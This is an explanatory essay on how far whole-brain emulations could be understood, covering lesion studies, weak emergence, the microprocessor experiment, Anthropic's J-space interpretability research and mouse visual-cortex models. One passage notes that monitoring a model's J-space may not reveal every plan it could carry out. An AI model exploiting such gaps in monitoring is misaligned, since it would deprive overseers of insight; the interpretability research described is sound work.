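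Much of what neurologists know about what brain regions do comes from patients with injuries. An injury usually damages several structures at once, and the rest of the brain adapts over the following months. In an emulation, researchers could remove a single type of cell for one second and then put it back. They could also switch off plasticity so that the rest of the brain didn't adapt. They could find out which stage of a task needs those cells by silencing them while an emulated person hears a phone number, keeps it in mind or recites it.

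A faster emulation would make slow processes easier to study. The 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain ran at 1/120 of natural speed, according to Asimov Press, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. At that rate, observing a year of learning would take 120 years. An emulation running at a hundred times natural speed would take less than four days. Running more machines allows many short experiments to be done at once, but it doesn't shorten a long one.

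The most informative method might be to replace part of the emulation with something simpler. Suppose researchers replace their detailed model of the circuit that steadies the eyes with twenty lines of equations, and the emulated woman reads, walks and catches a ball as well as before. The equations then capture everything about the circuit that those activities require, in a form a person can read. Each successful replacement would also be evidence of scale separation, since it would show that the discarded details were unnecessary, though only for the activities tested. If the replacement were a trained neural network, researchers would learn how complicated the circuit's function is but might still not know what it does.

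Finally, researchers could ask an emulated person what she notices. If she reports a grey patch in her vision or sudden, unexplained sadness after they change the model, they can link the change to an experience, which would be hard to do by watching her behaviour. But people have no access to most of what their brains do, so she would probably notice nothing if someone altered the cells that adjust her posture. A lesion may also damage the ability to notice its effects, as in some stroke patients who sincerely deny that they have a paralysed arm.

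All of these methods explain the emulation, and their results apply to the original brain only as far as the emulation is a good copy. *How Blue is the Sky?* warns against treating lifelike patterns of activity as proof that a simulated circuit works as the real one does. A poor copy is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn neuroscience from an emulation, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know why the machine behaves as it does, since the machine itself can still be studied.

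### Removing parts of the three-unit circuit

The three-unit circuit is small enough to show exactly what lesions can establish. Unit H1 fires when input A, input B or both are on, and excites the output. Unit H2 fires when both inputs are on, and inhibits the output twice as strongly. The table shows what the output does when an experimenter removes H1 or H2.

| A | B | Intact circuit | H2 removed | H1 removed |
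|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing H2 makes the circuit detect "at least one" active input instead of "exactly one". Because the table covers every possible input, it is certain that the output never fires without H1, and that H2 makes a difference only when both inputs are on, when it keeps the output silent.

No single middle unit detects "exactly one". The circuit loses that ability when it loses H1, but H1 also fires when both inputs are on. The circuit detects "exactly one" only by using H2's inhibition to counter H1's excitation.

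The lesions do not show what H2 responds to, either. The table would look the same if H2 fired whenever A and B matched, including when both were off, because the output is silent then anyway, though H2 would need a more complicated rule to do this. An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by recording H2 with both inputs off, so lesions and recordings work better together than either does alone.

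Lesioning can also fail to reveal a part that matters. Suppose the circuit has a spare copy of H1 with the same connections. With one input on, the output now receives 2 instead of 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 2 − 2 = 0 and stays silent. The circuit therefore works as before. Removing either copy of H1 doesn't change that, but removing both stops the output from firing. An experimenter who lesioned one unit at a time would conclude that neither copy does anything.

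### Too many pairs to test

Brains probably contain many backups of this kind, so experimenters would need to remove neurons in pairs as well as singly. The number of pairs among n neurons is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

One machine emulating a fly's brain at natural speed could remove each of the 140,000 neurons in turn, for one second each, in 39 hours. Removing each of the roughly 9.8 billion pairs in the same way would take about 310 years. A thousand machines could finish the pairs in under four months, but groups of three would take a single machine about 14 million years.

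A human brain has 86 billion neurons, which form about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs. Even testing only pairs, for one simulated second each, would take a million machines more than 100,000 years if each ran a thousand times faster than life. Adequate testing would take longer, because one second in one situation is a very limited test. A pair of neurons might matter only when the person is hungry, or only for remembering something the next day.

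Researchers therefore have to guess where to look, and a good guess can save a great deal of work. Suppose they know that a single neuron in the fly's brain is responsible for some response, and that silencing the others does not affect it. They can silence half the neurons, see whether the response survives, and repeat the process on the half that contains the neuron. Eighteen tests are enough to find one neuron among 140,000. No real brain would keep working normally with half its neurons silent, but less drastic assumptions also help. If a brain had 3,000 types of cell and all the cells of a type did the same job, an experimenter could remove whole types. One machine could test all of the roughly 4.5 million pairs of types in 52 days.

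In their work on the fly's antennae, Shiu and colleagues used a guided search to find three inhibitory neurons in their model that suppress a grooming neuron. They could ask a specific question because biologists already knew what the grooming neuron was for. For most of a human brain, nobody would know what question to ask, and a search guided by existing theories is likely to miss functions that nobody has thought of.

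### A model as complicated as the brain

Even with unlimited experiments, a complete model may be the wrong place to look for understanding. Bonini's paradox, named after the business professor Charles Bonini, is that a model becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as difficult as the thing it represents. Rosenblueth and Wiener made a related joke in 1945, quoted in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026): "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." The paper concludes that scientists should build partial models, constrained at a well-chosen level of description, because an exact replica is unattainable and models with too few constraints explain little.

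A whole-brain emulation would copy a brain so closely that reading through its parts would make it no easier to understand than the brain itself. This is a reason not to treat the emulation as an explanation, but researchers might still use it to find one. Unlike with a living brain, they could rewind it, copy it and remove pieces of it without permanently harming the original.

Researchers could use a running emulation to make and check simpler models. *On the nature of the stock market* recommends starting with a trivial model and adding detail until it captures the essentials. With an emulation, researchers could also start with a complete model and remove details until something goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom describe understanding as a "compressed representation" of a system's important aspects in the experimenter's mind, and the last version that still worked would be a candidate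 for one.

Climate science suggests what a community can achieve when no member understands the whole. *On the nature of the stock market* notes that some global climate models are so complex that each modeller specialises in one part, such as cloud formation, and very few people, if any, understand every detail. It calls such models extremely useful for prediction but perhaps not for scientific understanding. That seems too pessimistic, because a group whose members each understand one part, and roughly how it affects the others, knows much more than a group that can only run the program. Climate modellers do have an advantage over researchers studying an emulation, because people wrote the cloud routine to represent clouds, while nobody divided the brain into labelled routines.

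### When running the system is the only way to find out

Even when a system's rules are very simple, the only way to find out what happens may be to simulate it step by step. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system "weakly emergent" if someone could derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Because this is a claim about the system rather than about human limitations, even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster.

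Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, within an area of 51 by 109 cells.

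Someone who ran those 1,103 steps would know what happens but couldn't explain much of it. Bedau concedes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to follow, and can hide simpler explanations at a larger scale. If human decisions are weakly emergent, making an emulated man a job offer may be the only certain way to learn whether he will accept it.

People can still find general laws in weakly emergent systems. Another pattern of five cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without running the steps, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will have moved a million cells after four million steps. People can also run thousands of random starting patterns and count how often a glider soon appears. Bedau calls the result "a little probabilistic law".

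He also describes an experiment that resembles what people might do with an emulation. The physicist Norman Packard had written a program in which simple creatures search for food, reproduce and pass on their genes with occasional mutations. Bedau and others gave each creature a gene that set its own mutation rate. They suspected that evolution would favour a middle rate, because too many mutations destroy useful genes and too few produce nothing new. The rates did fall to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Then, at step 333,333, the experimenters scrambled every gene that controlled the creatures' behaviour. The theory predicted that mutation rates would rise, because the creatures no longer had useful genes to protect. The rates did rise, then fell again as the population recovered. Nobody could have calculated this result without running the program, but deliberately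 disturbing it still provided support for a short, simple explanation.

The strict claim about simulation may matter less than it seems to. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that the lack of a computational shortcut rules out only prediction that meets the highest possible standards, such as perfect precision or success in every case. In his example of a shortcut, a colony of bacteria starts with one cell, and every cell divides in each generation. Counting the colony after 20 generations takes 1,048,575 additions if the new cells are added one at a time. Doubling the count each generation takes 20 steps, and using the formula 2ⁿ takes even fewer. A process that follows a tedious rule may have a short description that nobody has noticed yet.

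Even where there is no exact shortcut, an approximate one may exist. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. They grouped the cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks followed. Some systems with no apparent shortcut became predictable at this coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) reports that this worked even for "rule 110", which can carry out any computation given the right starting pattern. It compares this with the air in an office, where the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, although physicists can describe the air as a whole quite well. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* (2020) defines a large-scale state as weakly emergent only if it can be compressed into a shorter description.

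These replies show that a system with unpredictable details can still be understandable at a larger scale, but not that brains are such systems. A gas follows simple laws because its molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, and neither is true of neurons.

### Why learned connections may resist explanation

That contrast with gases comes from Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). The paper's argument is probably the strongest reason to expect that an emulation would stay partly opaque. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of connection strengths, or weights. Engineers can inspect every weight, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt that they grasped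 how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. No such set of rules is known for Go. People have written instructional books about it for centuries, but any short list of rules leaves out much of what a strong player uses. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that most human abilities are more like Go, because they depend on facts about a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle would yield these facts, and people can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object. A short description of a brain could not contain all this, so a machine built from the description would not work as well as the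 brain.

Evidence from artificial networks supported the same conclusion. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers had generally been unable to shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not read even the smaller versions.

Learning rules and the brain's basic architecture may be easier to describe. Human DNA holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it repetitive, and contains only about 20,000 genes. Specifying each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses with just one bit would take at least 16,000 times as much information as DNA can hold. The rest of the information must come from experience, from chance, or from growth rules that turn a few instructions into a lot of structure. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

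Emulation is poorly suited to following this advice. A scan of an adult records the connections that decades of learning have produced, the part Lillicrap and Kording think is hardest to explain. It doesn't record the newborn brain or the experiences that changed it. To build an emulation that could learn, the builders would need to know how synapses change, and so would already understand some of the learning rules. They could then give identical copies different lessons, or alter a learning rule and see what a copy failed to learn. But to watch a mind develop from the beginning, they would need to emulate an infant.

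Lillicrap and Kording's argument is convincing about complete descriptions, but it doesn't rule out useful partial ones. Someone could understand how a brain stores and retrieves facts about objects without listing what it knows about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified models might help predict some things, such as eye movements. They also allow that brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks, for instance if brains divide neatly into modules. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) is more hopeful about artificial networks, because only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, and those sets may share essential properties that can be stated briefly. Researchers have also tried to explain artificial networks and a microprocessor, systems in which they could record everything.

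### Understanding some of it, and getting help

How much these limits matter depends on what people want to know. An employer who asks an emulated accountant to prepare a tax return needs to know whether she is honest and whether she makes mistakes, but not how she recognises balloons. Researchers might be able to find the circuits she uses when she deceives someone without understanding the rest of her brain. But partial understanding is risky if nobody knows what it leaves out. Circuits that researchers haven't examined might also contribute to deception, as the spare copy of H1 contributes to the three-unit circuit.

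AI tools could do much of the work that is too long or tedious for people. They could choose which neurons to silence, run the experiments, and look for simpler models that fit the results. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that humans will never understand a trained network but future superhuman AI systems will. Opacity is relative to an observer, so an emulation could be transparent to an AI system while remaining opaque to every human.

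People could at least check such an AI system's claims by asking it to predict the effects of a thousand untried lesions, then making those lesions in the emulation. If nearly all the predictions were right, the system would have found something real, even if its full explanation ran to a million pages. But a person who relied on its predictions would be like a clerk who knows what payslip to expect without knowing how the payroll program works. That person would learn more if the system could also produce a shorter explanation, simple enough to follow and accurate enough to predict the effects of most lesions.

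### Experiments on something that may suffer

Some of these experiments might be cruel, because a program that copies the causes of pain in a brain closely enough might feel pain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. In a later talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggested that an experiment too painful to perform on a living animal may also be too painful to perform on its emulation.

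He does not think every program deserves this caution. He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he once switched off his office computer and wondered whether he was killing the neural network running on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. On this view, taking apart the three-unit circuit does no harm, while a faithful emulation of a mouse would deserve roughly the consideration that people owe a mouse.

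Nobody knows how to tell whether a program suffers, and the risk is hard to dismiss for a system that has a counterpart of every cause of suffering in the original. Some philosophers think that no computer program could feel anything, and if they are right, the caution is unnecessary. It might also lead researchers to experiment on living animals instead of software. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also pointed out that scientists would probably have to experiment on real animals to make a virtual one accurate enough to replace them.

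Existing rules for animal research would conflict with the methods that make an emulation easy to study. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system, in which researchers need licences and must follow the "three Rs" by replacing animals with other methods where they can, reducing the number they use, and refining procedures to cause less suffering. An emulated mouse seems to qualify as a replacement for a living one only if it can't suffer. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would involve 310 years of a fly's experience, mostly with brain damage. Virtual painkillers would reduce the suffering but also change the brain activity researchers wanted to study. Researchers could reuse recordings without causing new experiences, but recordings alone often can't show what causes what.

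Saving and copying emulations raise questions that have never arisen in animal research. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper, asks when it would be acceptable to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what happens if someone ends one copy while others keep running. Restoring a saved state would remove the memory of a painful hour, but the emulation would still have gone through that hour. Emulating people also raises the question of consent. A woman might agree before her death to experiments on her emulation, but the emulation might wake up and refuse. If researchers then restarted it from an earlier state until it agreed, its consent would be worthless. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on how institutions are designed, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than a single central authority.

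The moral limit would be strictest for the emulations people most wanted to understand. Researchers could freely take apart a crude model of a brain, but the more faithfully an emulation copied a person, the more of these experiments would require that person's permission.

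## What happened when researchers analysed systems they could record completely

With a simulated chip or an artificial neural network, researchers can already do much of what they hope to do with an emulation. They can record every part, change any part and restart the system. If complete access makes systems less opaque, it should have made these ones less opaque. Neuroscientists have far less access to the visual cortex of a living mouse, but they have built models of it that they can study freely and then check against the animal.

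### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. The 6502 reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Circuits called adders do this addition. They are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors, which are electrical switches. Because Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip works, they could judge whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to a correct explanation of it.

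The researchers worked on a simulated copy of the chip. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring, much as neuroscientists trace a connectome. The copy runs the original games, so copying the parts worked, as Hanson expected it to work for brains. But the group knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. It also knew enough about chips to infer 1,018 transistors that the photographs didn't show, whereas neuroscientists can't fill the gaps in a connectome as confidently.

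Jonas and Kording treated the 3,510 transistors visible in the photographs as "neurons" and counted each switch from off to on as a spike. The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers recorded about ten seconds of each game without a player.

To imitate lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The remaining 1,565 made no difference. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

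The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, though a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that added two numbers while starting up, damaging the adder would stop only Donkey Kong, even though a fourth game might need the adder just as much. The 1,565 harmless lesions are ambiguous too, because some of the transistors involved may matter only later in a game. The lesions also left transistors stuck on, which is more like a neuron that never stops firing than one that has died. Forcing the transistors off might have given different numbers.

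Neuroscientists also ask what a neuron is "tuned" to, meaning what it responds to most strongly. Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to a certain brightness, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. These transistors were probably just more active at some stages of the game than at others, and the screen's brightness changed between stages.

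Jonas and Kording also analysed many parts of the chip together. When they averaged activity over regions, as some electrodes and brain scanners do, they found rhythms that differed from region to region and looked much like a brain's. These rhythms are a by-product of the computation and reveal little about how information flows. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet the group's activity was far from what independent transistors would produce. Recordings of real neurons show the same pattern. Neuroscientists often hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but it also appears in a chip whose interactions are very simple.

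Granger causality did slightly better. It tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

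Jonas and Kording also analysed part of the chip's wiring with software for finding cell types in a connectome. The software sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Some of the groups had real roles, such as storing a value between ticks of the chip's clock, but a list of such groups does not explain how the chip runs a program.

Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns that changed over time. One pattern closely followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. This was probably the most successful analysis, but they could recognise the patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

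### Whether better questions would have helped

Jonas and Kording largely agree with the objection that no engineer would study a chip this way, and describe their own use of the methods as "naïve". They write that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. The lesions would also have been more informative if they had controlled the program, for instance by making the chip repeat one calculation. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches. Their results therefore show that standard methods do not supply the right hypothesis even with unlimited data, but not that chips or brains are beyond understanding.

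The chip may also be a poor stand-in for a brain because it uses the same few circuits for nearly everything, whereas Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised. Lesions should reveal more in a system with specialised parts, as brain injuries in patients have for neurologists. In most other ways, the chip should be easier to understand than a brain, since it has only one kind of part, no noise and a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect any of their methods to work better on brains, but this seems too pessimistic for lesions at least.

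The study still worried many neuroscientists. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) calls it a "wake-up call" that changed how researchers evaluate brain scans.

Jonas and Kording hoped that others would use the chip to test new methods, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does this for measures of whether a simple description of a system matches the causes at work in its parts. Suppose someone claims that a certain instruction adds 1 to a register. A researcher can put 7 in the register in both the simple description and the transistor simulation, run the instruction in each, and check whether both end up with 8. The paper uses this general approach to compare descriptions of the 6502 at the level of transistors, gates and instructions. For another simulated system, it also includes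 deliberately wrong descriptions, such as one with a reversed rule, which a good measure should reject.

This measure is a much better test of understanding than a tuning curve, but it doesn't find explanations. People supplied all three descriptions of the chip and worked out the gates by hand. Researchers with a working emulation could use such a measure to check a theory of how the emulation remembers faces, but someone would have to propose the theory first.

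### Looking for concepts inside a language model

People designed the 6502, so a correct explanation of how it worked existed before Jonas and Kording began. Artificial neural networks are more like brains in this respect. Engineers choose a network's general structure, but training sets the connection strengths, and nobody knows in advance what those strengths will do.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the state and adds to it. Engineers can record all these numbers, but a single number rarely stands for anything recognisable. Researchers therefore look for "features", combinations of numbers that stand for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To find them, they often train a second network to rebuild each state from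 a few items in a large dictionary of features. They then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. A "circuit" is a group of features in which earlier ones cause later ones, and researchers can trace which features led to a particular output.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, and someone still has to interpret every feature, according to Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A circuit diagram also explains only one output at a time.

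Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried a cheaper method. They asked which words each internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. In their formula, h is the state at some layer. J is a matrix that records how a small change in h alters the model's final state, averaged over a thousand pieces of text. W is the part of the model that turns a final state into a score for each token:

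word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The functions "norm" and "softmax" only rescale the numbers. The averaging matters more because it separates a general disposition to produce a word from effects specific to one sentence. The calculation gives a ranked list of words for any layer and any point in the text.

In one example, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked highly in the middle layers. To test whether this affected the answer, the team replaced the part of the state that corresponded to "spider" with the same amount of "ant". The model then answered "6". This is strong evidence that the model had first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs.

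The team tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match the swap in 54 per cent of trials with the smallest of three Claude models and in 70 per cent with the other two. The team then tested whether one swap would work for many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the answer whether the question is about the capital, the language or the continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap.

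At any moment only about 25 of these word-related patterns are noticeably active. Gurnee and colleagues call the states that a small number of them can produce the "J-space". It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, but it has a disproportionate influence on reasoning. The team showed this with 90 two-step questions. It first found the model's representation of the unspoken middle step by another method, then split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it:

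| What the team swapped | Approximate share of the representation's variation | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 10–15% | 61% |
| The part outside | 85–90% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 85–90% | 6% |

The part outside therefore seems to influence these answers mainly by changing the J-space.

### What the language-model work has not explained

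The J-space seems to play little part in much of what a language model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks depend on the language of the passage, but only the first used the representation the team had changed.

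The team also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns across a range of layers. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions and recognise whether a text was positive or negative, but its scores on translation, summaries and two-step questions fell well below those of a smaller Claude model. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

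The 10 per cent figure measures variation in a set of numbers, not how much they contribute to the model's behaviour or how much of the model the team has explained. Identifying a concept also doesn't explain how the model uses it. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, does not show how the model relates the three. Gurnee and colleagues say that they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space and can't predict which new tasks will depend on it. In roughly the first third of the layers, their method finds almost nothing meaningful, either because the model has no such concepts there or because the method misses them. Even in later layers, they can't make sense of some of the word lists.

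Several experiments gave negative results. For example, swapping one small number for another usually had no effect. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the team may have looked for them in the wrong place, since the team's method can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would reveal every plan a model might carry out, because a well-practised behaviour might not pass through it.

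There is little independent evidence yet. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), whose comments appear in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They helped to develop the theory that inspired the study. According to this theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised systems. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the report changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an openly available model. Larger tests by people who don't work for Anthropic would be more convincing.

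### How far artificial networks resemble brains

Artificial networks are a better guide than the chip to how hard an emulation would be to understand. Their connections hold a huge amount of specific knowledge, which is why Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could describe a trained network briefly. Researchers could also run some of the same experiments on an emulation, such as replacing one internal state with another and seeing whether the answer changes.

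People who study networks have the advantage of being able to examine earlier versions, whereas an emulation of a fifty-year-old would come with none. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model with the version that existed before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. The earlier version already had a J-space, but it didn't yet react to a user's message from the assistant's point of view. Researchers could find out when the J-space first appears by saving more versions during training.

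Brains are also much larger. Mitelut uses an estimate of 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, or more than fifty for each of those parameters. Describing a synapse may also take several numbers, some of which change over time.

A network produces the same internal states every time it runs on the same input, while neurons behave partly at random. This randomness matters little for an emulation, because researchers could rerun it with the same random numbers. Chaos would be a harder problem. Gurnee and colleagues' method relies on estimating what a very small change to a state will do later. If small changes in a brain quickly grow into large ones, the estimate may be useless after a second or two.

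The most important difference is probably the architecture. In a language model, every layer reads from and adds to the same state, and the final state translates directly into words. These two design choices make the word lists possible. Brains have no known state that every region uses in the same format. Information in a brain also travels back and forth between regions, whereas in a language model it passes through the layers once for each token. And people think partly in images and planned movements, for which there may be no words.

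Still, people would understand an emulation's outputs. Every motor neuron drives a known muscle, so researchers could ask which internal states make a hand more likely to close. They could also ask which states make an emulated person more likely to say "spider", though the path from a thought to the tongue muscles would be much longer and less direct than the path from an internal state to a word in a language model.

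### Finding a neuron's favourite image

Vision researchers can't know the full state of a living mouse's visual cortex, but they can control exactly what the mouse sees. For decades they chose the pictures themselves, often simple edges and stripes, so they could discover that a neuron responded best to a particular feature only if they had thought to test it.

Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used an artificial neural network to choose which images to show. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and trained the network to predict each neuron's response to an image. The network had three layers shared by all the neurons, followed by separate weights for each one.

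A computer can then use the network to find the image that should excite a given neuron most. It starts with an arbitrary picture and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the predicted response. It changes all the pixels slightly in the right direction and repeats until the predicted response stops rising. The experimenters then show the final picture to the same mouse and check whether the real neuron responds as strongly as the model predicted.

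A tiny example shows what this can reveal. Imagine a neuron that sees only four pixels, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and responds with a strength of:

top left + bottom right − top right − bottom left

If the left half is white and the right half black, the response is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. If the top half is white and the bottom half black, it is also 0. An experimenter who tried only these edges would think the neuron didn't respond to patterns at all. But if the top left and bottom right pixels are white and the other two are black, the response is 2. A search that adjusts one pixel at a time would soon find this small checkerboard.

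Real neurons surprised researchers in a similar way. Fabian Sinz, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that some neurons responded best to checkerboards or sharp corners, rather than the simple edges that the "current dogma" had led the team to expect. An earlier version of the study, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that the images found by the search excited their target neurons significantly better than images from a simpler, linear model did.

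This is firmer evidence than the transistors' tuning curves. Jonas and Kording only observed that some transistors were active when the screen had a certain brightness, whereas Walker and colleagues chose the image, so they know it caused the response. But the result doesn't show how the neuron came to prefer checkerboards or what the mouse uses it for.

### A model that works for new mice

Walker and colleagues had to train a network on recordings from the animals they wanted to study, and a recording session lasts only about an hour. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by combining data from many animals. They showed videos to 14 mice and recorded about 135,000 neurons in all. They trained the main part of their network, called the core, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight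 of the mice. For a new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the smaller parts around it. One part computes what the mouse sees from the direction of its gaze, another accounts for whether it is running and how wide its pupils are, and a third links the core to each recorded neuron.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and real responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the neurons' noise. With the shared core, the typical neuron's score passed 0.65 for every new mouse with less than 30 minutes of recordings. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means that the model predicted only about 42 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could. On the same data, the design was still 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than an earlier model.

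The model also predicted responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as moving dots and drifting stripes. The team measured which angle of pattern each neuron preferred in living mice, then presented the same patterns to the model and compared the model neurons' preferences with the real ones. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the typical difference was 4 degrees.

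The most relevant test for emulation involved a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that scientists recorded and then sliced up to map its wiring. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the recordings, and researchers can use it to predict how the tissue, which no longer exists, would have responded to new videos. Each neuron in the model has a list of 512 numbers that describes what it responds to. The team used these numbers alone to predict which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to, with 32 per cent accuracy compared with 9 per cent by chance. Companion studies used the same numbers to help predict which neurons connect to each other.

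However, Wang and colleagues' model would be useless for many of the experiments people hope to do with an emulation. Its neurons are only outputs of the core and don't send signals to one another, so silencing one would have no effect on the rest. The core is also a trained network, and nobody has explained how it works. The model is therefore hard to understand, as the brain is, though it is much easier to experiment on. It covers only part of the visual system in mice watching a screen with their heads held still.

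Researchers have tried to make such models smaller. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes a search for two-layer networks that still predict how neurons in mice and monkeys respond to images. A person is more likely to understand two layers than a large core, but a small model may predict a neuron's responses without working in the same way as the neuron.

### Why full access was not enough

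Of the three systems, researchers had the most complete access to the chip and learned the least from it. Jonas and Kording could record or damage every transistor, but almost everything they could say about how the chip works came from engineering textbooks. Walker and colleagues could record only some of a mouse's neurons, yet they discovered that those neurons had preferences experts had not expected.

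They succeeded partly because they asked a narrower question. A computer can search for the image that excites a neuron most, and an experimenter can check the result the same week. The question "How does this chip run Donkey Kong?" doesn't specify what to search for. Gurnee and colleagues also had a definite question, about which words a state makes more likely, and a theory from neuroscience that suggested what else to test. But the answers are narrow too. Nobody has used the images that most excite a mouse's neurons to work out how it recognises a hawk, or a list of words to work out how Claude writes fluent Spanish.

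It also helped that people could recognise the answers. They could look at an image or read a word, whereas Jonas and Kording could not interpret the six patterns in the chip's activity until they compared them with signals they already knew. In a brain, activity close to the senses and muscles corresponds to things people can recognise, while activity in between mostly doesn't, although an emulated person could describe some of it.

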